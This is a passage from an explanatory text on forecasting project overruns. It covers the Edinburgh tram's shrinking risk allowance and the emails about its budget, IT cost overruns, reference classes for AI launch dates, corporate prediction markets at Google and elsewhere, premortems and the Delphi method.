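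With only ten projects, these chances are a little too high. If the payroll agent is a typical member of the group, it is equally likely to rank in any of 11 positions, from ahead of all ten to behind them all. The chance that it needs no more extra time than project 8 is 8 in 11, or 73%. To have at least an 80% chance of finishing on time, the company should use project 9 and plan for 44 weeks.

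A list of finished projects also leaves out abandoned ones. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's expert about similar groups, and he recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. If the bookkeeping company had abandoned three products besides the ten in the table, only 77% of its projects would have finished, so no amount of extra time would give it an 80% chance of finishing.

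The British transport guidance, *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), applied the same steps to money. It used data from 172 completed roads and 46 railways, among other projects. A planner who wanted a 50% chance of keeping a railway within budget had to add 40% to its estimated cost, or 57% for an 80% chance. For a road, the figures were 15% and 32%. The 50% figure suits a government with many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others, but a city building its only tram line needs the 80% figure. The guidance gave no such figures for delays because Flyvbjerg lacked the data.

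### An allowance that shrank to nothing

Edinburgh's council created a company, Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), to deliver the trams. In December 2007 the council approved a line from the airport to Newhaven, in the north of the city. The line was due to open in the summer of 2011. TIE estimated the cost at £498 million, and the council had £545 million to spend.

Treasury rules from 2003 required planners to raise their cost estimates to allow for optimism bias. The rules drew on a review of 50 public projects, which suggested starting with an extra 44% for "standard" civil engineering and 66% for "non-standard". In 2005 TIE classed the tram as standard, saying the reviewers had advised this. The review's standard category contained three projects, all roads.

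At the time, the available funding was 54% more than the basic cost, which was enough to cover an allowance of 44% but not the 66% for non-standard projects or the 57% for railways in the newer transport guidance. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and Optimism Bias* quotes Mr Bourke, TIE's risk manager until 2007, as saying that the higher allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system". TIE then reduced the 44% allowance.

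| Year | Estimated cost | Allowance | TIE's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | £484 million | 24% for risk and optimism bias together | Progress in managing 237 identified risks |
| 2006 | £500 million | 12% for risk, none for optimism bias | A risk estimate that should be high enough nine times in ten |
| 2007 | £498 million | 15% for risk, none for optimism bias | The same, and contracts meant to pass risks to the builders |

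The people responsible for each risk judged how well they had dealt with it, and TIE cut the allowance to match. But a team that underestimates a project's cost will probably also overestimate its own ability to control that cost. Letting the team reduce the allowance because it thinks it manages risks well brings back the bias the allowance is meant to correct. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that he would accept a reduction only for a team with a documented record of beating the average, and that he had never seen a reduction turn out to be justified. TIE was a new company that had never delivered a major project.

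Aiming for 90% confidence did not solve the problem, because TIE calculated it from its own staff's estimates. The staff estimated how likely each risk was and what it might cost, and a computer combined these estimates into thousands of possible outcomes. An extra 15% was enough in nine out of ten of those outcomes, whereas the records of real railways showed that 90% confidence required an extra 68%.

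The government's rules were too optimistic as well. They required planners to add an allowance for optimism bias to an average estimate of the known risks, but let them reduce that allowance to 6% by the time a project was ready for final approval. TIE claimed that its approach was more cautious, but the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* calculates that the rules required £72.6 million for the line and a planned branch, compared with TIE's £51.6 million. Following the rules would have added only £21 million, a small fraction of the eventual overrun.

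TIE had received a better warning in 2004, when the engineering consultancy Arup reviewed one of the planned lines for the Scottish Parliament. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million. Using the railway figures, Arup calculated that they would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup found the case for a smaller allowance weak. Bourke had read the review, but TIE still used the older Treasury figures in 2005.

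Flyvbjerg had led the work on the transport guidance, so he was judging a company that had ignored his own numbers. Still, he found TIE's approach generally similar to that of other such projects at the time.

### The risk manager's emails

TIE's plan depended on finishing the designs and moving underground pipes and cables before the main builders started work. By the autumn of 2007 it was clear that the designs would be late, and the work on pipes and cables was also falling behind schedule. The builders refused to bear the cost of these delays. They agreed a price that rested on a list of assumptions, and TIE would have to pay extra whenever one proved false. The inquiry accepted that TIE's staff had at first misunderstood the agreement, but did not accept that they could still have misunderstood it when they signed the contract in May 2008.

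As the builders' price rose, TIE offset the increase by cutting its risk allowance. In February 2008 a senior manager, Mr McGarrity, circulated a budget in which the allowance had fallen from almost £49 million to £30.3 million while the total stayed the same. The new risk manager, Mr Hamill, emailed that day to object that "the risk has not actually been transferred or closed". Hamill testified that McGarrity became angry when they discussed it. McGarrity did not remember this, but the inquiry believed Hamill.

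Soon after the contract was signed, Hamill followed an instruction to cut another £1.3 million. The spreadsheet's formulas prevented the change, so he typed fixed numbers over them and sent the result to his colleagues. He wrote of the council's officials, "I doubt they will notice what I have done". TIE had also lowered its confidence level from 90% to 80% without drawing the council's attention to the change.

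These emails are unusually good evidence of strategic misrepresentation, because Hamill wrote them at the time and explained what he was doing. However, they concern the last few months and sums that were small compared with the overrun. The much larger reductions between 2005 and 2007 could have come from sincere confidence, although TIE's staff knew they might lose the project if they made an honest allowance.

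### What the tram cost

The trams started running on 31 May 2014, on a shorter line that stopped at York Place in the city centre. The council put the cost at about £776 million. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* puts it at £835.7 million, after adding items such as legal claims and the cost of extra borrowing. An extension to Newhaven opened in 2023 at an estimated cost of £207 million. The Herald reported that the extension's business case included £50 million for optimism bias.

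A reference class forecast would also have been too low, but much more useful. In 2007 the estimate without any risk allowance was £449 million. Adding 40% gives £629 million and adding 57% gives £705 million. Both figures are rough, because the percentages exclude inflation and the estimate includes it. Even the shortened line cost more than either figure. But both are far above the £545 million available, so councillors could have seen that they had less than an even chance of finishing the line with that money.

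The inquiry blamed the failure mainly on TIE for signing the building contract before the designs and underground work were complete. It thought an honest risk allowance would still have fallen far short of the overrun, but might have led the council to renegotiate the contract or build less. It recommended that outside experts review such assessments and that the government update its figures at least every five years. The UK government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* covers later research for the transport department that measures delays as well as costs.

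### How far projects overrun

Flyvbjerg has published average results for 2,062 projects of eight types. The table covers five of those types and compares costs and benefits with the forecasts made at the final decision to invest.

| Type of project | Average cost compared with forecast | Average benefit compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 96% higher | 11% lower |
| Rail | 40% higher | 34% lower |
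| Tunnels | 36% higher | 19% lower |
| Power plants | 36% higher | 6% lower |
| Roads | 24% higher | 4% lower |
| All eight types | 39% higher | 6% lower |

Averages are less useful for IT projects, because a few exceed their budgets by far more than the rest. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, analysed 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Most overruns were fairly small, but extreme ones were much more common than they would be under a bell curve, and followed a power law. Delays followed the same pattern in the projects for which they had data. They suggest this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another so closely that one fault can set off a chain of others, and they reproduced the pattern in a computer simulation.

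Suppose one project in ten costs at least double its budget, an overrun of 100% or more. If overruns followed a bell curve centred on zero, about one project in 190 would overrun by at least 200%, and one in seven million by at least 400%. If they followed a power law in which the share of projects halves each time the overrun doubles, those figures would be one in 20 and one in 40. Under the power law, a planner who looked at ten such projects would have a 78% chance of seeing no overrun of 400% or more, and might conclude that overruns that large don't happen.

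Germany's motorway toll for lorries is an example of such a disaster. It was due to start in January 2003, but its developers had been too optimistic about the software, and it began only in 2005. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the delay cost the government €156 million a month in lost tolls.

### Does the method make forecasts better?

When Flyvbjerg introduced the method in 2006, his evidence for its accuracy came mainly from psychology experiments. In one, new students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Other students first had to report their own entrance scores and estimate their peers', and their ratings were 20% lower but still too high. A company that uses a reference class should probably expect less lateness overall but still large errors on single projects, as in the tutorial study by Buehler and colleagues.

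Testing the method on real projects is difficult because a forecast can change the result. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that "if the money is there, it's going to be spent". If a railway stays within a budget that planners have raised by 57%, the forecast may have been right, or the contractors may have spent whatever was available. A fair test would compare similar projects with and without the extra allowance, looking at how much they spent as well as how often they overran.

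Flyvbjerg recommends making the reserve hard to draw on and writing contracts in which the client and the builder share savings and overruns. A company can do something similar with dates. The bookkeeping company could keep 20 weeks as its engineers' target while promising customers the payroll agent in 44 weeks.

In 2019 Peter Love, Lavagnon Ika and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui disputed Flyvbjerg's explanation for overruns, arguing that the planning fallacy does not adequately account for them. Sceptics in project management usually attribute overruns to changes of plan, complexity, bad weather or difficult ground. Flyvbjerg replies that bias is the root cause, because planners know about these problems and still underestimate them in project after project.

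That reply doesn't fit everything that happened in Edinburgh. For three months, TIE failed to tell its designers about important changes to the route plans, so they kept working from the wrong ones. In 2011, 302 pipes and cables were still in the way along 700 metres of one street after a contractor had supposedly moved them. Those mistakes would have cost money under any forecast. But a forecaster doesn't have to settle the argument about causes. If past projects were also badly managed, their overruns already include the cost. Those overruns also reflect the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau described, because past projects had to look good enough to win approval too.

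The size of an overrun depends on which figures one compares. In Edinburgh, the council's £776 million was 42% above the £545 million budget, while the inquiry's £835.7 million was 68% above TIE's £498 million estimate. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* gives 52% after inflation. None of these figures allows for the missing stretch of line. Anyone building a reference class has to measure overruns the same way for every project, and the British government did not always do so. It took overruns measured from the final decision to build and applied them to an earlier stage of planning, when more could still go wrong.

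The method also does little to stop people who want a misleading forecast. Flyvbjerg therefore wants independent reviews, and professional or even criminal penalties for those who repeatedly produce misleading figures. The inquiry likewise asked Scottish ministers to consider making misleading reports a criminal offence. Penalties might have deterred Hamill from altering the spreadsheet, but they could encourage people to hide honest mistakes, as fear did at Nokia.

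### Hirschman's hiding hand

In the 1960s the economist Albert Hirschman argued that some ignorance is useful because planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to solve them. They therefore start projects that an accurate forecast of the difficulties would have scared them away from, and some of these turn out well. Hirschman called this effect the "hiding hand". The Sydney Opera House seems to support him, since most politicians would have rejected it at its real price but few people would now want Sydney to be without it.

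On average, the projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost more than forecast and had lower benefits, so unexpected benefits didn't make up for unexpected costs, as they should have if Hirschman were right about projects in general. An optimistic project can still be worth building if it has room for error. TIE expected the tram's benefits to be worth 1.77 times its costs. With the average errors for all eight types of project, that ratio would fall to about 1.2 (1.77 × 0.94/1.39), and the tram would still be worth building. If its errors were average for rail, the ratio would be about 0.83, and the line would cost more than it was worth.

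The hiding hand may therefore be harmless for a road with a wide margin but expensive for a tram. The inquiry concluded that the shortened line would have failed the test even at £776 million. Hirschman's argument also leaves out what else the money could have paid for. Edinburgh had to borrow an extra £246.5 million, and repaying it will take about 1% of the council's yearly revenue budget for 30 years.

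### Choosing a reference class for AI

TIE chose roads rather than railways as its reference class, which lowered its starting allowance from 66% to 44%. For an AI milestone, the choice of reference class can determine whether the forecast date should move later or earlier.

Suppose the bookkeeping company also wants an agent that can prepare complicated tax returns, which no AI model can yet do reliably. The company expects to launch in 12 months because its staff think models will be good enough in six months and the product will take another six to build and test.

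One possible reference class is software projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 106 projects at one company, which on average took twice as long as estimated. Another is forecasts of AI test scores, which have often underestimated the pace of progress. In the table, the doubling comes from the software study, and the halving is an invented correction for such underestimates.

| Reference class | Waiting for a good enough model | Building and testing | Launch |
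|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own plan | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Late software projects | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| AI test scores | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Test scores for the model, software projects for the product | 3 months | 12 months | 15 months |

The last row is the most sensible because it separates the capability forecast from the delivery forecast. It assumes that the engineers cannot start building until the model is good enough. If they can do all the building and testing while they wait, the launch is 12 months away, and faster progress in AI won't bring it forward.

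Each class has weaknesses. Some AI forecasts, including AI 2027's for its first year, predicted faster progress than occurred, so halving the wait would be a mistake if the company's staff are already enthusiasts. AI systems also tend to score well on tests before agents can do the same work reliably in an office. The software records may be out of date because AI now writes much of the code, though it may not have shortened privacy reviews or customer trials. Updating the figures every five years would be much too slow for a technology that changes this fast.

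The company's own recent launches would be a better reference class, if there have been enough of them. Well-known AI products would be worse, since Tesla's robotaxis and Apple's Siri attracted so much attention partly because they were late.

Flyvbjerg thinks truly unique projects are rare, though he concedes that reference classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technology. He found that managers who consider their IT projects unique do significantly worse than others. Even if an AI company believes nobody has ever built anything like its product, it could at least look at other first attempts, such as the pioneering chemical plants in the RAND study. If several classes seem reasonable, the company can use them all and treat the spread of dates as part of its uncertainty. It should choose the classes before calculating any dates, so that nobody can pick the one that fits the budget.

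## Prediction markets, premortems and other ways to draw out doubts

A reference class shows how late similar projects ran, but it leaves out what staff know about the current one. A test engineer, for example, may have worked out that testing needs six weeks when the schedule allows two. Companies have tried several ways of drawing out such knowledge, including letting staff bet on whether a project will finish on time.

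### Betting on a launch date

Suppose the bookkeeping company issues a contract that pays $1 if its agent ships by 1 September and nothing if it doesn't. The contract trades at 80 cents. A matching contract, which pays $1 if the agent is late, costs 20 cents.

The test engineer thinks the agent has only a 30% chance of shipping on time, so the "late" contract looks cheap. A buyer gains 80 cents if the agent is late and loses 20 cents if it isn't. By the engineer's estimate, the average profit is 50 cents (0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 20). As doubters buy "late" contracts, the price of those contracts rises and the price of "on time" contracts falls.

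*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) explains that a contract that pays $1 with probability p is worth p dollars on average, so people can read a price of 80 cents as an 80% chance. But the price isn't always the traders' average estimate. If everyone stakes the same sum on whichever contract looks cheap, a price of 80 cents means only that 80% of traders put the chance above 80%. Their average estimate could be anywhere from 64% to 96%, a range that the economist Charles Manski derived in 2006.

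The engineer also needs somebody to bet against, who can be hard to find in a small company. Some companies use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts the price after each purchase. Under a formula by the economist Robin Hanson, a trader who moves the "on time" price from p to r receives b × ln(r/p) if the agent ships on time and b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is late. The company chooses b, and a negative result is a loss for the trader. With b at $100, moving the price from 80% to 30% earns the engineer $125 if the agent is late and costs $98 if it isn't. Traders do best on average by moving the price to the probability they believe. The company covers any net loss by the market maker, which is at most $69 if the price started at 50%.

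Anonymity matters because a bet against the launch is a criticism of the people running it. Yagudin and colleagues note that an anonymous bet is less risky than speaking up, but making the anonymity credible takes extra work. If only three people know the test plan, a manager who sees the price drop can guess who traded. A fall from 80 cents to 40 also doesn't show whether traders are worried about testing or something else, so somebody still has to find out what the doubters know.

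### Google, Ford and a third company

The largest study of such markets is by Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. They analysed trading at Google, Ford and an anonymous maker of basic materials, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) named as Koch Industries in a draft with the same title. The draft gives these figures:

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
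| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| What traders and experts both forecast | Demand for products | Weekly car sales | Economic statistics |
| Squared error compared with the experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

The rewards were small. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on prizes, or about $25 to $100 per active trader, and Koch's only reward was publicity for its best traders.

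A squared error about a quarter lower means a typical miss was about 14% smaller. Ford's result is impressive because its experts forecast sales for a living, but it rests on only 78 forecasts. If the traders and experts had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap that large about one time in ten. Google's result is statistically much stronger, but its "experts" were product managers who may not have tried very hard when the market's organisers asked them to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges.

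Ford's other market did badly. Employees bet on whether focus groups would like proposed car features, and they gave a fair chance of success to features with mixed support among staff. None of those features reached the required level of interest. The market ran for only 15 days before Ford changed its format, so traders had little time to learn.

None of the comparisons with experts covered launch dates, but Google ran markets on whether projects would finish on time, and these showed the strongest optimistic bias. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that an "on time" contract trading at 50 cents paid about 25 cents on average. Forecasts of demand and product quality had no clear optimistic bias, and traders were slightly pessimistic about outside news.

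### Who was too optimistic at Google

People working on a project, and their friends, made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet that the project would go well. They may have been overconfident, or may have wanted management to see a high price. Programmers and staff at headquarters, who knew the company well but had less at stake in any one project, tended to bet the other way and made money.

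New employees were optimistic too, especially about deadlines and demand. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they had not yet learned that Google's deadlines were goals rather than forecasts. Google advised setting goals that staff would meet about 65% of the time, so a newcomer who took such a goal for a forecast would have overpaid for a contract that paid out if the goal was met.

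Mood also affected prices. When Google's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes rose by three or four cents before falling back, which is hard to explain as an attempt to impress managers. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz had earlier found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike (*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, 2008). Forty bets from one office may therefore reflect only a few independent opinions.

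The optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the period. Experienced traders bet against it, and traders who lost money were more likely to stop trading. But this took two and a half years, and within a single market the bias tended to grow as trading went on. A company that opens its first market on its most important launch shouldn't expect traders to correct the bias by the launch date.

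Bo Cowgill had helped to create Google's market, so he had some interest in its success. Some of the best evidence that the market was useful is an anecdote from the same draft. For six quarters in a row, Google had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had given each attempt poor odds. A manager told a company meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and hired an executive that quarter.

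### Siemens and Hewlett-Packard

The best-known prediction market on a software deadline is an experiment at Siemens that Gerhard Ortner described in 1998. According to a summary that Yagudin and colleagues quote, the traders correctly concluded that the company would definitely miss the deadline, while its usual planning tools suggested it could meet it. At Hewlett-Packard, a market among employees forecast printer sales better than the company's own process did.

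Both companies used real money and subsidised the traders, who numbered only 20 to 60. The Siemens market revealed something that the staff knew but the official plan left out, which is just what a company would want from a market. But the result covers only one deadline, and simply assuming that the project would be late might have worked as well.

### Why companies dropped them

Dozens of large companies, including Microsoft, have tried internal prediction markets. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) lists markets on a product's schedule and its number of bugs. Few companies kept their markets for long. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when the academics who helped run it left. Yagudin and colleagues, who advised a lending company against starting a market, say they are much surer that such markets fail to catch on than they are of the reasons.

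Cost is part of the explanation. A question costs $1,000 to $40,000 if 20 employees each spend one to four hours on it and their time costs $50 to $500 an hour. A market with fewer people costs less, but one confident trader can then set the price. Questions also need careful wording. For example, traders will argue about the answer to "Will the agent ship by September?" if the company releases the agent to fifty customers on 31 August.

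Gambling law mattered more to the fate of Google's first prediction market, Prophit, than its accuracy did. Google had meant to turn Prophit into a public product, according to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. It lobbied American regulators for permission, but political support for loosening financial rules faded after the 2008 crisis. Prophit closed in 2011. Securities law limits even internal markets, because a price showing that a major product is about to fail may be inside information. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

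Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a prediction market closed or restricted after traders forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects, which they could not name, became a notorious failure. This looks like the deaf effect, but the managers may have already known about the trouble and wanted to protect morale, or they may have feared having to tell shareholders.

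Dan Schwarz met politer resistance at Waymo, where he built a trial market on safety measurements. A vice-president said the forecasts would help spread information between divisions, but also that his own division was trying to restrict it. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page had set a milestone of 1,000 driverless rides a week within a year. Five years later, Waymo was giving between 50 and 200. Schwarz thought a market might have helped. It's reasonable to guess that some engineers doubted the date, but nobody can check without a market or written forecast from that time.

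Some managers had little use for more accurate forecasts. Schwarz later offered Google's supply-chain teams better forecasts of how many computers its data centres would need. Most of the managers accepted that a prediction market would be more accurate, but their superiors judged them on whether the forecasting process was transparent and easy to adjust. The old forecasts also helped decide which parts of the business got scarce equipment, and a market might have disrupted how it was shared out.

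### Markets inside AI companies

Schwarz started a second market at Google in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022. That year the market hosted a contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with questions such as whether Google would add one to Gmail by spring 2023. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schwarz recalls that staff who worked on language models were much less surprised than Google's executives. But most of the contest's questions were about Google's own plans, and the executives needed to know what OpenAI and Microsoft would do.

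Schwarz concluded that a company should start its internal prediction markets with questions about competitors, because the answers won't embarrass anyone inside the company. This makes the markets easier to use for capability forecasts than for delivery forecasts, although employees' private knowledge is most valuable for delivery.

Google's market was still running in 2026, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). Anthropic announced its own in 2024, with a "focus on decision-makers". Neither company has published a comparison of recent prices with its actual launch dates, so there's no public evidence that either market has improved an AI company's schedule.

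Public betting sites are not a substitute for a company's internal prediction market. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned staff from betting on confidential information and dismissed someone who did. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports that in May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using company secrets to make more than $1.2 million from bets about search trends. An engineer who bets publicly against their employer's launch date could lose their job or face charges. The public markets on AI are also of little use to planners. Asterisk counted dozens of them, with $25 million in bets, mostly on which company would have the top model on a given date.

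Cheap AI forecasters could make thin trading less of a problem, but they would lack the private knowledge a company wants from its staff.

### Imagining that the project has failed

A premortem needs no software, money or lawyers. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article for Harvard Business Review, *Performing a Project Premortem*. The bookkeeping team could hold one in June:

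1. The team lead explains the plan to everyone.
2. The lead announces that it is now next spring and the launch has been a disaster.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have a full list.
5. The lead uses the list to strengthen the plan, and returns to it in later months.

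In a premortem, everyone is assigned to find faults in the plan, so a test engineer with doubts doesn't have to interrupt a plan that everyone else seems to like, as they would in an ordinary meeting. Someone with a good objection also looks cleverer than someone with nothing to say.

Advocates often say that premortems make people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, a figure Klein's article attributes to an experiment in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989). The experiment examined how people explain events and did not test whether their explanations were correct. Participants explained events that were either certain or uncertain, and set in either the past or the future. They gave longer explanations with more specific incidents when the event was certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference.

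The experiment therefore supports telling the team that the project has definitely failed instead of asking what might go wrong. It gives little reason to think that asking the team to imagine it is already next spring adds anything. It also does not show that the team will think of the real cause, since a longer list can contain more wrong guesses.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method, such as listing the plan's pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other methods did.

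The result is encouraging because planners are usually overconfident, but the experiment measured confidence, not whether the plan would have worked. If a premortem lowers confidence equally in good and bad plans, it won't help a company decide which launch to postpone. A company with many projects could test this by choosing half of them at random for premortems, recording each team's estimated probability of finishing on time, and later comparing the two groups' Brier scores.

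People may also hold back during a premortem, blaming late chips because that is safer than blaming the chief executive's choice of date. The lead could collect the written reasons without names and read them all out, although colleagues might still recognise who wrote what.

### Assigned critics and real ones

A company could instead appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job in the meeting is to argue against the plan. This guarantees that the group hears objections and gives the critic an excuse for making them, but everyone knows that the critic may not believe any of them.

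In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Brown and Rogers compared groups that included a person who really disagreed with groups that had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three versions of the devil's advocate role they tested. In another experiment the same year, Nemeth and others found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of further arguments for what they already believed. Having heard the other side, they may have felt that they had dealt with it.

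Devil's advocates can still be better than nothing. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only received an expert's recommendation. Nemeth compared devil's advocates with real dissenters, but a company may not have any, or may not be able to persuade them to speak.

If the bookkeeping company already has a test engineer who doubts the date, it should invite that engineer to the meeting rather than ask somebody from marketing to play the sceptic. It would also have to protect the engineer afterwards, because a real dissenter, unlike an assigned devil's advocate, may get a reputation for being difficult, and the legal protections for AI workers cover only some kinds of warning.

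### Estimates in rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts disagree anonymously. The experts make their estimates separately, a coordinator sends everyone the results and the reasons without names, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat this until the estimates stop changing much.

Suppose five people at the bookkeeping company estimate how many weeks remain until launch, and answer 10, 11, 12, 12 and 22. The median is 12, even though the person who answered 22 is the only one who knows about the testing. The coordinator then circulates everyone's reasons, including "the tests take six weeks and the plan allows two". In the next round the answers are 14, 15, 16, 17 and 22, and the median rises to 16. In an open meeting, the team lead might have said "about 11 weeks" first, and the others might have adjusted their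 answers to fit.

In an early trial that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds and some corrections by the researchers, the answers ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody could check which answer was right. The experts may have converged because they learned something or because they disliked disagreeing with the group.

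Later studies did check accuracy, and Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They also beat a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Many of the studies used students who answered general-knowledge questions and had no stake in a launch. Still, this is better evidence of accuracy than exists for the premortem, and the method takes little more than a few emails.

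### What a manager can still do

Each method deals with a different part of the problem, and a determined manager can get round all of them.

| Method | What it helps with | How a manager can still disregard it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Silence, and biased estimates once traders have gained experience | Close the market, or call the price gossip |
| Premortem | Silence, and overconfidence in a plan | File the list of risks and keep the date |
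| Devil's advocate | Silence, because somebody has to object | Treat the objections as part of the exercise |
| Real dissenter | Biased estimates, by making others think again | Hear the dissenter out and overrule them |
| Delphi | Biased estimates, and silence if the names stay secret | Announce the target anyway |

These methods are better suited to Nokia, where many managers privately disbelieved the dates they were reporting, than to the Challenger launch. None of the methods would have been much use the night before that launch, because Boisjoly and Thompson had already voiced their doubts and needed somebody with the power to stop the launch to accept those doubts.

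A company can make a pessimistic result harder to overrule by deciding in advance how it will respond to one. The bookkeeping company might agree in May that if the "on time" price is below 40 cents on 1 August, the chief executive must either postpone the launch or explain to the board in writing why not. The chief executive could still keep the date, perhaps for good reasons, but couldn't later claim not to have known about the doubts.

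Such a rule also gives people a reason to distort the price. A team whose bonuses depend on the launch might buy "on time" contracts to keep the price above 40 cents. Hanson and Ryan Oprea have argued that such manipulation can improve a market's accuracy, because better-informed traders can profit by betting against it. That works only if enough well-informed people are free to bet against the team, and a company of forty people who all want the same bonus may not have any.
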